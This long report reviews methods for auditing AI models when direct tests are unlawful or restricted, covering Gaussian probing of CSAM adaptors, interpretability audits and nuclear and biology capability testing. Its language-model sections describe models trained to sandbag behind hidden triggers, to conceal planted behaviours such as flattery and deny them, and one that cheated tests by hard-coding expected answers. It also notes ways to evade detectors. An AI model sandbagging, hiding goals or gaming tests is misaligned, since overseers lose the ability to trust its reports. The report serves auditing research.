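The figure is the recall, not the accuracy. Accuracy normally means the share of all the classifier's decisions that are right, including decisions about harmless files. A classifier that labelled every file as CSAM would also have 100% recall. Gaussian probing did far better than that, but it did make mistakes. If the comparison for the largest model included about 500 ordinary and 500 adult adaptors, the reported rates mean that it labelled about 30 of them as CSAM, alongside the 74 real ones. (False alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged files on a platform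 where CSAM adaptors are rarer.)

Suriyakumar and colleagues are more cautious than the press reports. They present the results as evidence that the classes are separable "under the current data conditions", and do not claim near-perfect detection in deployment.

Even as a recall figure, 100% is only an estimate from a small sample. If the true recall is p and the cases are independent, the probability of detecting all n adaptors is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% lower bound:

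p = 0.05^(1/n)

If a method catches all 18 CSAM adaptors, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is about 85%. A method that misses 15% of CSAM adaptors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18. Pooling all 126 adaptors would raise the bound to about 98%, but it would combine separate classifiers for three different base models, and a platform needs to know how well each one works.

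The cases may not be independent, because one person may have made several of the adaptors, perhaps from the same pictures or as successive versions of one file. If the 18 files came from six people, and each person's files would all have been caught or all missed, the sample would count as six independent cases and the lower bound would fall to 61%.

Related files would also cause a problem in cross-validation, because the classifier could train on one version of an adaptor and be tested on another. It might recognise the maker's habits without learning anything general about CSAM. The researchers could reduce this risk by keeping all of one maker's files in the same test group, as they kept datasets together in the controlled study. They would first need to know who made each file, which may be impossible for anonymous uploads.

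The researchers also compared several options before choosing which layers to record and how to combine them. The best way of combining them differed between base models. If they compared the options on the same adaptors that they used for the final scores, those scores would be slightly too high. The ways of combining layers differed only marginally in their results, so that choice probably inflated the scores very little, if at all. The choice of layers mattered more, since using a single layer gave worse results.

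### Labels and sources

The bounds above also assume that the labels are right. Suriyakumar and colleagues withhold the source of the CSAM adaptors, how they obtained them and how the labels were verified, reasonably, so that nobody can use the paper to find the files. But this means an outsider can't tell whether the labels are based on seized training pictures, an offender's description or something else. If they are based on descriptions, some of the "CSAM" adaptors may have been trained on other material.

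The labels for the public adaptors are also uncertain. The researchers suggest that some of the adult adaptors the classifier flagged as CSAM may really have been trained on it, in which case the true false positive rate would be lower than reported. Recall could also be lower than the reported 100%. If the adult class contained unknown CSAM adaptors and the classifier labelled some of them as adult, the researchers would have counted these misses as correct answers. The 100% therefore applies only to CSAM adaptors that the authorised organisations already knew about.

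Known files may also be unusually easy to detect. An adaptor that was noticed because its maker advertised it openly may have been trained on little besides abuse images. A maker who mixed in other material or hid the file's purpose might have escaped notice. In tests on lawful stand-ins, Africa and colleagues found that their detector's confidence that an adaptor was trained on children rose with the share of children in its training pictures.

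The largest uncertainty is that the CSAM adaptors and the comparison adaptors may have come from different sources. The comparison files all came from one public platform. If the CSAM files came mainly from closed forums, the two groups may differ in training software, exact base model version and local habits. A classifier could then learn to recognise the source instead of the content. The pairwise test from the controlled study would help, but it would require several separate collections of CSAM adaptors. A simpler check would be to collect harmless adaptors from the same sources as the CSAM ones and see how many the classifier flags.

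Africa and colleagues had two collections of bird pictures from different sources. When they trained their detector on adaptors from both, it separated birds from other subjects with an AUROC of 0.957. When they trained it on one source and tested it on the other, the AUROC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other. The detector had learned something about birds in general, but much of its performance depended on having seen the source before. Some of the loss may come from the difference in species, because one collection covered only woodpeckers.

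The computers used for the test could create a similar problem. The researchers note that the same adaptor may give slightly different activations on different hardware, and argue that these differences are unrelated to class. This is a reasonable assumption if the same machines processed all three classes. But the CSAM adaptors stayed with the authorised organisations, and if those organisations used their own machines, every CSAM signature might contain the same small numerical trace. The false positives are some evidence against this explanation, because a classifier relying on a trace found only in the CSAM files should rarely flag other files. Running some ordinary adaptors on the machines used for the CSAM files would show whether the hardware affected the results.

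### Four probes instead of 512

Using so few probes for the largest base model made the random error in its signatures about 11 times larger. To check whether the choice of probes matters, the researchers averaged different subsets of the probes and trained classifiers to tell which subset an average came from. The classifiers failed on all three base models, whatever the size of the subsets. This suggests that the choice of probes doesn't push the signatures in a consistent direction. The check doesn't show how far an average of four probes can stray from the average that 512 would give for the same adaptor.

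With four probes, the classifier still caught all 74 CSAM adaptors, so the extra error evidently did not cause it to miss any. The error may have contributed to the 4.21% false positive rate among ordinary adaptors, which was more than four times the rate on the smaller models. But the base model also differs, so the comparison can't establish the cause. The researchers could test this lawfully by running 512 probes on only the ordinary and adult adaptors and counting how many labels change when they keep just four probes.

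### Attempts to replicate the results

No independent group appears to have repeated the CSAM test. According to Zewe, the work was a spotlight paper at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026, and the team plans to evaluate the method on a larger set of adaptors. The workshop's website, ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026), describes double-blind review of papers of two to eight pages. Anonymous reviewers have therefore assessed the work, but they would not normally rerun an experiment and could not have obtained the files for this one. The abstract on the conference site contains no new or changed figures.

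The closest to a replication is a comparison by Africa and colleagues, who rebuilt Gaussian probing and ran it with 1,024 probes on lawful adaptors for one base model. In the table below, the first row covers all seven categories, and the other rows cover the apparent age of the people in the training pictures and the genus of animals or plants.

| Task | Gaussian probing, AUROC | Direction of the strongest weight change, AUROC |
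|---|---|---|
| Seven categories | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| Apparent age | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| Genus | 0.860 | 0.987 |

These results support the idea that activations from random noise reveal what an adaptor learned. They also suggest that reading the weights, which doesn't require running the model, can work as well or better. Combining the two methods raised the AUROC on the seven categories to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each seems to detect something the other misses.

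The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gaussian probing, because Africa and colleagues recorded activations from only one layer, while Suriyakumar and colleagues combined several. Africa and colleagues also thank Suriyakumar and his co-author Ashia Wilson for discussions. Such discussions are normal, but they make the work a little less independent.

A method can also have a high AUROC and still mislabel a fair number of models when there are several categories. On the seven-category task, Gaussian probing averaged only about 82% accuracy across the categories, and the weight-based signature about 74%. Most of the weight-based errors confused similar kinds of natural images, and age was the easiest category to separate from the rest. That is encouraging for child safety, but recognising that an adaptor was trained on children's faces falls far short of recognising CSAM.

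Detection became harder when the UK researchers deliberately concealed what an adaptor had learned. The AUROC of their signature for age fell from 1.00 to 0.83 overall. It was 0.96 for children but only 0.68 for the intermediate "youth" group. The paper compares these results with a chance level of 0.33, which would be right for accuracy across three groups. Chance for AUROC is 0.5, so the result for youths is much closer to chance than the paper's comparison suggests. That matters because the law protects teenagers as well as young children. The researchers also found two other moderately effective ways to evade their detector, but withheld the details.

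*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026), by another group, proposes a similar approach that combines several kinds of evidence, including a model's parameters and the path it follows while denoising. The paper doesn't test the approach, leaving controlled experiments to future work.

Outsiders will find it hard to repeat even the lawful parts of the original study exactly. Suriyakumar and colleagues plan to delete their collections of adult pictures and the adaptors trained on them, because some of the people shown may not have consented. Another laboratory would have to build new collections, ideally from pictures whose subjects agreed to this use. The researchers also ask anyone who finds a way round the method to report it privately and wait for a fix before publishing. This protects organisations that may be using the method, but known weaknesses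 may not be published for some time.

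## Can internal inspection assess a whole model, or a language model?

An auditor who screens an adaptor has the base model, so they can see exactly what the uploader changed. They can also compare the file with other adaptors whose training content is already known. An auditor checking a complete image generator or chatbot for a dangerous capability often has neither a base model nor similar models with known training content to compare it with.

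If a developer trained the model from scratch, there is no earlier version to compare it with. Labelled examples are also scarce, because there are far fewer complete models than adaptors. One hosting platform reports that its users train hundreds of thousands of new adaptors in a single month, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues. Even a good collection of complete models would be hard to use, because models with different designs have different layers, so the 500th activation in one has no counterpart in another.

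There may also be no trace of specialization to find, because a general-purpose model can have the capability through concept fusion alone.

Using interpretability (the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour) to audit a model's ability to generate CSAM is "unexplored", according to Kale and colleagues. The adaptor studies from the same year examine weights and activations but don't assess complete models. Most of the evidence on complete models comes from language models. Researchers can lawfully plant a harmless secret in a language model and test whether auditors can find it.

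### Linear classifiers on activations

A language model computes a list of activations for every token at every layer. A tester can record the activations at one layer for two kinds of text and train a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart. Each training example is a text instead of an adaptor, so a single model can supply thousands of them.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested such classifiers in a blind contest at the UK AI Security Institute. A model sandbags when it conceals its abilities during a test. A red team prepared five language models. Two performed below their ability unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three were benign, though the red team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made any of them. It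 had 160 person-hours to work without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them.

The blue team used classifiers to look for signs of deception. To train them, the team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, then gave it true and false statements and recorded its activations. The table shows how confident the team was, after each phase, that each model was sandbagging.

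| Model | Truth | Confidence after phase 1 | Confidence after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one kind of test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It probably overstated its confidence, because winning required at least 90% on every sandbagging model.

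The classifiers did better than the team's conclusions suggest. They gave Cedar clearly raised deception scores across many tests, but the team didn't trust them and relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. The team had some reason for caution, because the classifiers also responded to harmless habits in Baobab and Oak, such as overusing double negatives, and there was no good way to correct for this. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set.

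In the second phase, the team fine-tuned models on one correct answer to a test and measured how much their scores rose. This exposed Cedar. It would probably have exposed Oak too, since Oak's score on the relevant test rose by 35 percentage points when the researchers tried it after the contest. But one benign model also improved by 10 points on a science test. Fine-tuning on a correct answer was the most effective detection method in the contest, but a tester could not lawfully use it for CSAM, because the correct answer would be an abuse image.

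Two sandbagging models are too few to estimate an error rate. Both also came from the same original model, and the red team directly trained them to sandbag. A model that learned to sandbag another way might be easier or harder to catch.

### Sparse autoencoders

A linear classifier looks only for the property that the tester trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder can suggest properties that nobody thought to look for. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

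h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

In this formula, b is a fixed offset, each d is a pattern called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current token. Training penalises both errors in the sum and the use of many features at once, so most strengths are zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example, "government regulation".

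Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to look for planted secrets. In one case, they trained a model to answer questions as though the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) while denying that it knew the user's gender. They scored each feature by its average strength multiplied by log(1/d), where d is how often the feature is active in general text. A feature active 1% of the time gets a multiplier of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for one active half the time, so common, uninformative features rank lower. The researchers gave the results to a smaller language model, which had to guess the secret.

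The features generally improved the guesses, and so did a simpler method that reads the model's provisional next-word predictions from a middle layer. Methods based only on prompting worked better than either. Features from the original model, which had no planted secret, mostly gave no benefit. This control matters because a guesser might do better just from having more text.

A larger blind test gave a less favourable result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of one language model, including flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on fictional documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour, which made 56 models.

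The auditor was another language model. It could chat with its target and use one additional tool, and then it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right, and ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used another language model to write varied inputs for the target to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Five tools that used internal activations, taken together, raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest document-trained models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

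Sparse autoencoders did help in some cases. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the success rate of audits from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. But the researchers had developed their tools on this model and 11 others, so the result is weaker evidence than success on an unfamiliar model would be.

Some failures came from the auditor rather than the tool. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, which indicated the right subject but not the cheating itself. The auditor, however, kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

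Image models pose a further problem. Kale and colleagues note that researchers usually have to obtain and generate images to work out what a feature represents. Nobody outside an authorised body could lawfully do that for a feature that responds to abuse imagery. An auditor could lawfully identify separate features for children and for adult nudity, but finding both in a model would be another component test.

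### Comparing a model with its predecessor

When a developer has fine-tuned an existing open-weight model, the auditor may be able to get both versions and run them on the same inputs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 fine-tuned language models. They ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in activations at a middle layer:

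δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

They then used two methods to interpret δ. One lists the words that the model associates with δ. The other adds a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added. One model had learned to prefer cats from training data containing only number sequences. Its word list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and with δ added, it brought cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

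An automated auditor used these results to guess what each model had been fine-tuned for, and a separate language model graded the guesses from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the auditor had identified the broad subject.

| Evidence available to the auditor | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to both versions | 91% | 30% |
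| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to both versions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

Even the auditor that asked no questions saw text that the model wrote with δ added, so the evaluation still relied partly on generated text. If the content is prohibited, exaggerating what the fine-tuning added could produce the output that the auditor must avoid. The word lists don't require the model to write anything, and 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model.

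The auditor may not need the model's immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues also compared some fine-tuned chatbots with the raw models that developers had turned into the original chatbots. The difference then included all the ordinary chatbot training too, but the auditor did about as well as with the immediate predecessors on the five planted false beliefs they tested.

These results apply mainly to narrow fine-tuning. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left few or no traces. When the researchers fine-tuned on equal amounts of specialized text and ordinary web text, the auditor's average grade no longer exceeded 2. The method is therefore suited to finding out what a specialized model was trained for, but much less suited to a general-purpose model that learned a dangerous capability as a small part of varied training. It can't be applied to a model with no predecessor.

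Kale and colleagues say that researchers have not thoroughly explored this approach for image generators, particularly for adaptors. Gaussian probing is closely related because it also looks for changes in a model's activations on inputs unrelated to the harmful content.

### Circuit discovery

Circuit discovery is a search for the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. The researcher typically starts with two inputs that differ in one relevant respect and should lead to different answers. They run the model on both, then repeat one run with a single component's activations replaced by those from the other run. If the model's preferred answer changes, the component matters for the task. Software can repeat this for many components and connections and discard those with no noticeable effect, leaving the circuit.

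Internal inspection could in principle help with general-purpose models if it examines how a model does something instead of what somebody changed in it. Kale and colleagues list automated circuit discovery as a technique that might help audit specific capabilities, but they don't report an audit that used it. They also suggest looking for the neurons that let an image model combine adult content with children, and reducing those neurons' influence.

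Finding a circuit requires a task that the researcher can run and a way to measure success, so finding the circuit for a prohibited combination would normally require making the model perform it. The researcher could instead look for the circuit that combines a child with glasses, and check whether the same components combine other harmless pairs. Shared components would be some evidence that the model has a general mechanism for combining concepts. If each pair used different components, the researcher would learn little about the prohibited combination from studying harmless ones.

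### Scoring a text without sampling any

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A tester can therefore give it an existing text and calculate how likely the model would have been to write it, without letting the model write anything. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the calculation is

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, 0.01. If a second model gives the same tokens 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the probability is 0.1, so the second model is ten times as likely to write that answer. A tester can use this calculation to measure probabilities far too small to detect by sampling. An answer with a probability of one in a billion would almost never appear in a few thousand attempts.

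A text may score highly just because it uses common phrases, so the tester should compare its score with that of a similar text that contains a factual error. A low score may mean only that the model would have worded the answer differently. A model trained to refuse may also give the opening words a low probability even if it gives the rest a high probability, so the tester should look at the score for each part of the text as well as the total.

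Minder and colleagues used this kind of scoring to check whether their fine-tuned models relied on the difference δ. For each token, they replaced the part of the activations that lies along δ with the same part from the predecessor. For example, if δ points along the first of two activations, and the values are (6, 7) after fine-tuning and (2, 5) before, the replacement gives (2, 7). They then measured how well the altered model predicted existing texts.

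The change worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary web text in two of them. Making the same replacement along randomly chosen activation differences generally had little effect. The fine-tuned models were evidently using this direction to predict the fine-tuning data, and two of them were also using it on ordinary web text, where it made their predictions worse.

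The main difficulty with scoring is that the tester needs the text. For hazardous biology, the tester must keep a correct set of dangerous instructions, although the model doesn't have to produce new ones. The nearest equivalent for an image generator is to compare its errors on sample pictures, so testing for CSAM would require abuse images.

### Readable information may not be usable

One objection to all of these methods is that a model may not be able to act on the information in its activations. Suppose a tester gives a language model passages about virology and cooking, and trains a linear classifier on the model's activations to tell them apart. The passages themselves contain that information, so the classifier's success shows that the model represents the topic of what it reads, but not that it could write a correct laboratory protocol. Similarly, an image generator might represent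 the difference between two kinds of picture without being able to draw either of them well.

Researchers can partly answer this question by changing a model's activations and observing the effect, as Minder and colleagues did. If removing a piece of information makes the model worse at a task, the model was probably using it. A control model that lacks the capability also helps, because a method that gives the same result for both models is not measuring the capability. But even a successful intervention shows only that the information contributes to a task, not that the model can do the whole task reliably enough to cause harm.

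The opposite error, missing a capability the model has, is more dangerous for an auditor. Cywiński and colleagues found that internal methods worked less well when the model was asked directly for its secret, because it could refuse without using the secret. Its activations then contained evidence of the secret in only some responses. An auditor who avoids prohibited prompts has a similar problem, since harmless inputs may never activate the capability.

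This is also a reason to doubt that Gaussian probing would work on a general-purpose image generator. An adaptor made for one kind of content may affect the model's response to almost any input, including random noise. A general model that can combine children with adult content may do so only when a prompt asks for both. A normal response to noise would then be very weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

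### Validation without illegal examples

A tester can't know how often a method misses dangerous models without trying it on models known to be dangerous. For CSAM, those models may be illegal to possess, and confirming that a general-purpose model is one of them would require testing it directly.

The blue team in the sandbagging contest could make its own positive examples by telling the model to underperform. Before relying on a classifier, it checked whether the deception score rose as the model's performance fell. This check led the team to correctly disregard the classifiers for Oak. The same check for CSAM would require asking a model to generate an abuse image.

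The language-model studies show that lawful analogues, the obvious alternative, can easily mislead. In AuditBench, auditors' average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, even though the planted behaviours were the same. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one type of training could give false confidence in tools that fail on harder models.

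In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models almost entirely on examples related to the secret, which made the internal methods "unrealistically effective" for one of the secrets. To correct this, they retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related material. Real capabilities usually develop during much broader training, so even the retrained models may be too easy a test of these methods.

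Validation is still possible despite these problems. A tester can measure the false positive rate without illegal examples by running the method on harmless models, preferably ones with unusual but innocent features like those in the sandbagging contest. A method that often flags such models is not worth pursuing. To measure the detection rate, an authorised body could run the method on prohibited models and return only the scores, much as such bodies did for the CSAM adaptors. The body would also need authority to run the direct test to establish which general-purpose models have the capability.

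Researchers could test this method further on lawful image models before asking for that help. A blind auditor could inspect the activations of the filtered and unfiltered generators from the study of children in glasses, and predict which ones would most easily produce images of children in glasses. Poor predictions would be a strong reason not to rely on the method, though good ones would not prove that it works for CSAM.

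### Filtering and unlearning as a test case

Research on removing hazardous knowledge from language models offers another lawful test, because the researchers know what they tried to remove and can try to restore it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on ordinary and filtered versions of the same data. The filters removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

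Both filters first used a list of key terms to flag documents that might be relevant. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training data and 9% in a smaller final set. The other filter did the same in the main data, but in the final set it removed only the flagged documents that a classifier labelled hazardous, about 5% of the set.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on hazardous biology text to see whether the knowledge would return. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods could resist. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, and none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined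 with supplied information. The unfiltered model was fairly weak, scoring about 50% on a four-choice biology test where guessing gives 25%, so there was less knowledge to remove than in a leading commercial model.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model and usually gives much weaker protection. O'Brien and colleagues report that further fine-tuning can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps. They quote earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in the model.

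Circuit breaking, one of the comparison methods, shows why internal inspection could mislead an auditor. It trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to those it produced before, while activations for ordinary text stay the same. This is meant to erase any information about the hazardous text that a linear classifier could detect. A classifier might therefore find nothing in such a model even though a moderate amount of fine-tuning would restore the knowledge. An auditor who saw the same result for a filtered model and a circuit-broken one could not tell which was safer to release.

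O'Brien and colleagues emphasise evidence from test questions and attempts at retraining, which does not show whether internal measures would have predicted which models recovered the knowledge. They have released the models, so this can be tested. A blind auditor would inspect each model and predict how many training steps would restore the knowledge, and other researchers would then fine-tune the models and count the steps. A useful internal measure would clearly distinguish knowledge that the model never learned from knowledge that it only suppresses.

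Success on biology might not carry over to images, where a little fine-tuning undid most of the effect of filtering images of children out of the training data. A language model may have to learn many separate facts to recover its knowledge of biology, while an image generator may need to learn only one missing concept, which it can combine with what it already knows. An auditor could therefore correctly conclude that a concept is absent from an open-weight image model but greatly overestimate how long it would take someone to put it back.

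## How are weapons and cyberattack capabilities tested when the direct test is restricted?

Testers of weapons and cyberattack capabilities depend much less on internal inspection than testers of CSAM capabilities do, because they can usually prompt the model lawfully and read its output. Their difficulty is finding out whether the output would work. They need classified data to check an answer about warhead design, a laboratory to check a biological protocol, and a target network to check a cyberattack.

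### Nuclear answers that a company cannot mark

A company can ask its own chatbot how to design a nuclear weapon, but it can't have a cleared expert check the answer, because confirming a classified detail would disclose the secret. Company scientists can check the original nuclear science, which WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan* notes is 80 years old, against published sources. But they can't tell whether a model has correctly worked out something beyond the published literature, which is what they most need to know.

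Government testers work around this restriction by running the model where the data is kept. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the nuclear stockpile within the US Department of Energy, began working with Anthropic in April 2024 to assess its Claude models. According to WIRED, the department already had Top Secret cloud servers, where NNSA red-teamed successive versions of Claude. In October 2024 a presidential order, the *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, directed the department to seek, within 120 days, the ability to test AI models rapidly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks.

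The best-documented product of this work is a tool for monitoring users. Recognising a dangerous question takes less secret knowledge than marking the answer to it, so NNSA could share a list of warning signs even though it couldn't share its data. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the process:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year.
2. They drew up a list of indicators that separate conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.
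3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.
4. Anthropic generated test prompts from NNSA's examples and ran the classifier on them. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

In FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company invented the more than 300 prompts to protect users' privacy. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

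Together, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, since only that mix gives 96.2% accuracy when every error is a missed concerning prompt. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that flags none of 80 could still have an actual false positive rate above 3%. Even a 1% rate would be a problem in real traffic, where concerning prompts are much rarer. If one conversation in 10,000 were concerning, the classifier would raise about a hundred false alarms for every real case it caught.

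Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the first test because the red-teamers didn't write their prompts to match NNSA's list.

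These figures measure how well a filter recognises questions, not what Claude knows about weapons. Anthropic's account gives no results from the earlier year of red-teaming.

Government evaluators have published very little on nuclear capability either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact point for AI companies on testing, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators test what the model can do and not just how well it refuses. CAISI also draws on a taskforce with experts from the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and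 other bodies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But no government body appears to have published a nuclear result for a named model, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers found nothing or found something too sensitive to publish.

This kind of testing also depends on the company and the government working together. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March 2026 that President Trump had directed federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by August the NSA was taking a key role in a new voluntary testing programme, but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

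U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 27 July 2026, would direct NNSA to set up a permanent evaluation programme. The national laboratories would test whether advanced models generate sensitive nuclear information, bypass their safeguards or behave deceptively, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026).

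### Biology questions and harmless sequences

In biology, the hard part is finding out whether a model's answers would help someone do the laboratory work. Developers mostly rely on question sets and on design tasks that use harmless material.

To build a question set, specialists write questions about practical problems and keep the answers private. They then compare the model's score with that of human experts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports results on a set of virology questions with images. Experts averaged 22.1%, Opus 5 scored 59%, and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, scored 47%. To estimate the most the model could do, the company also tested a version with its harmlessness training removed, and reported the highest score from any version.

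The design tasks replace a dangerous organism with a safe one. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score highly. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given this task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Opus 5 did better than three-quarters of them. In another task, the model predicts which altered shells of adeno-associated virus (AAV) will assemble properly. AAV doesn't cause disease, and researchers use it to carry gene therapies. The data for both tasks is unpublished, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

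Anthropic calls success on these design tasks "necessary but insufficient" evidence that a model can design novel biological sequences or predict their properties. A poor score would therefore be reassuring if the testers had tried hard enough to get a good one, but a model that scores well may still fail at everything after the design.

Models now commonly score well on these tests, so the tests have become less useful for ruling out danger. Opus 5 passed Anthropic's threshold for "notable" capability on the virology questions and on two longer tasks about acquiring and designing viruses, though it barely passed on one of them (0.802 against a threshold of 0.80). Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. It applies the safeguards meant for a model that can anyway, so the exact answer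 matters less.

The company concluded that Opus 5 was below its threshold for novel weapons, partly because other evidence suggested that an earlier model, Mythos 5, was stronger in this area. For the same reason, it ran only automated tests on Opus 5. This saves a lot of expert time, but if the company misjudged Mythos 5, it has probably misjudged Opus 5 too.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Only laboratory work can show whether a high exam score translates into practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading chatbots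 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The chatbots ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help without those filters.

The participants attempted five tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goal of each task but gave them no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, which was AAV. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

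| Outcome | Chatbots and internet | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |
| Typical task, estimated afterwards | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The groups differed by one person on the main measure, so the trial gives no evidence that chatbots helped novices complete the whole sequence, but it doesn't rule out an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

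The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that chatbot access makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate reduction, no effect and more than a doubling. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%.

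Other results also suggest a small benefit. People with chatbots grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The chatbots were weakest at DNA assembly, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from text.

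Many participants may not have used the chatbots as well as they could have. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded a picture, although a large part of the work is judging by eye whether cells are healthy. But people who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more use would have helped.

Models have also improved since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the risk from today's models. It better supports the conclusion that testers shouldn't treat exam scores as a measure of practical help, since models in mid-2025 already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks.

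### What a harmless virus leaves unknown

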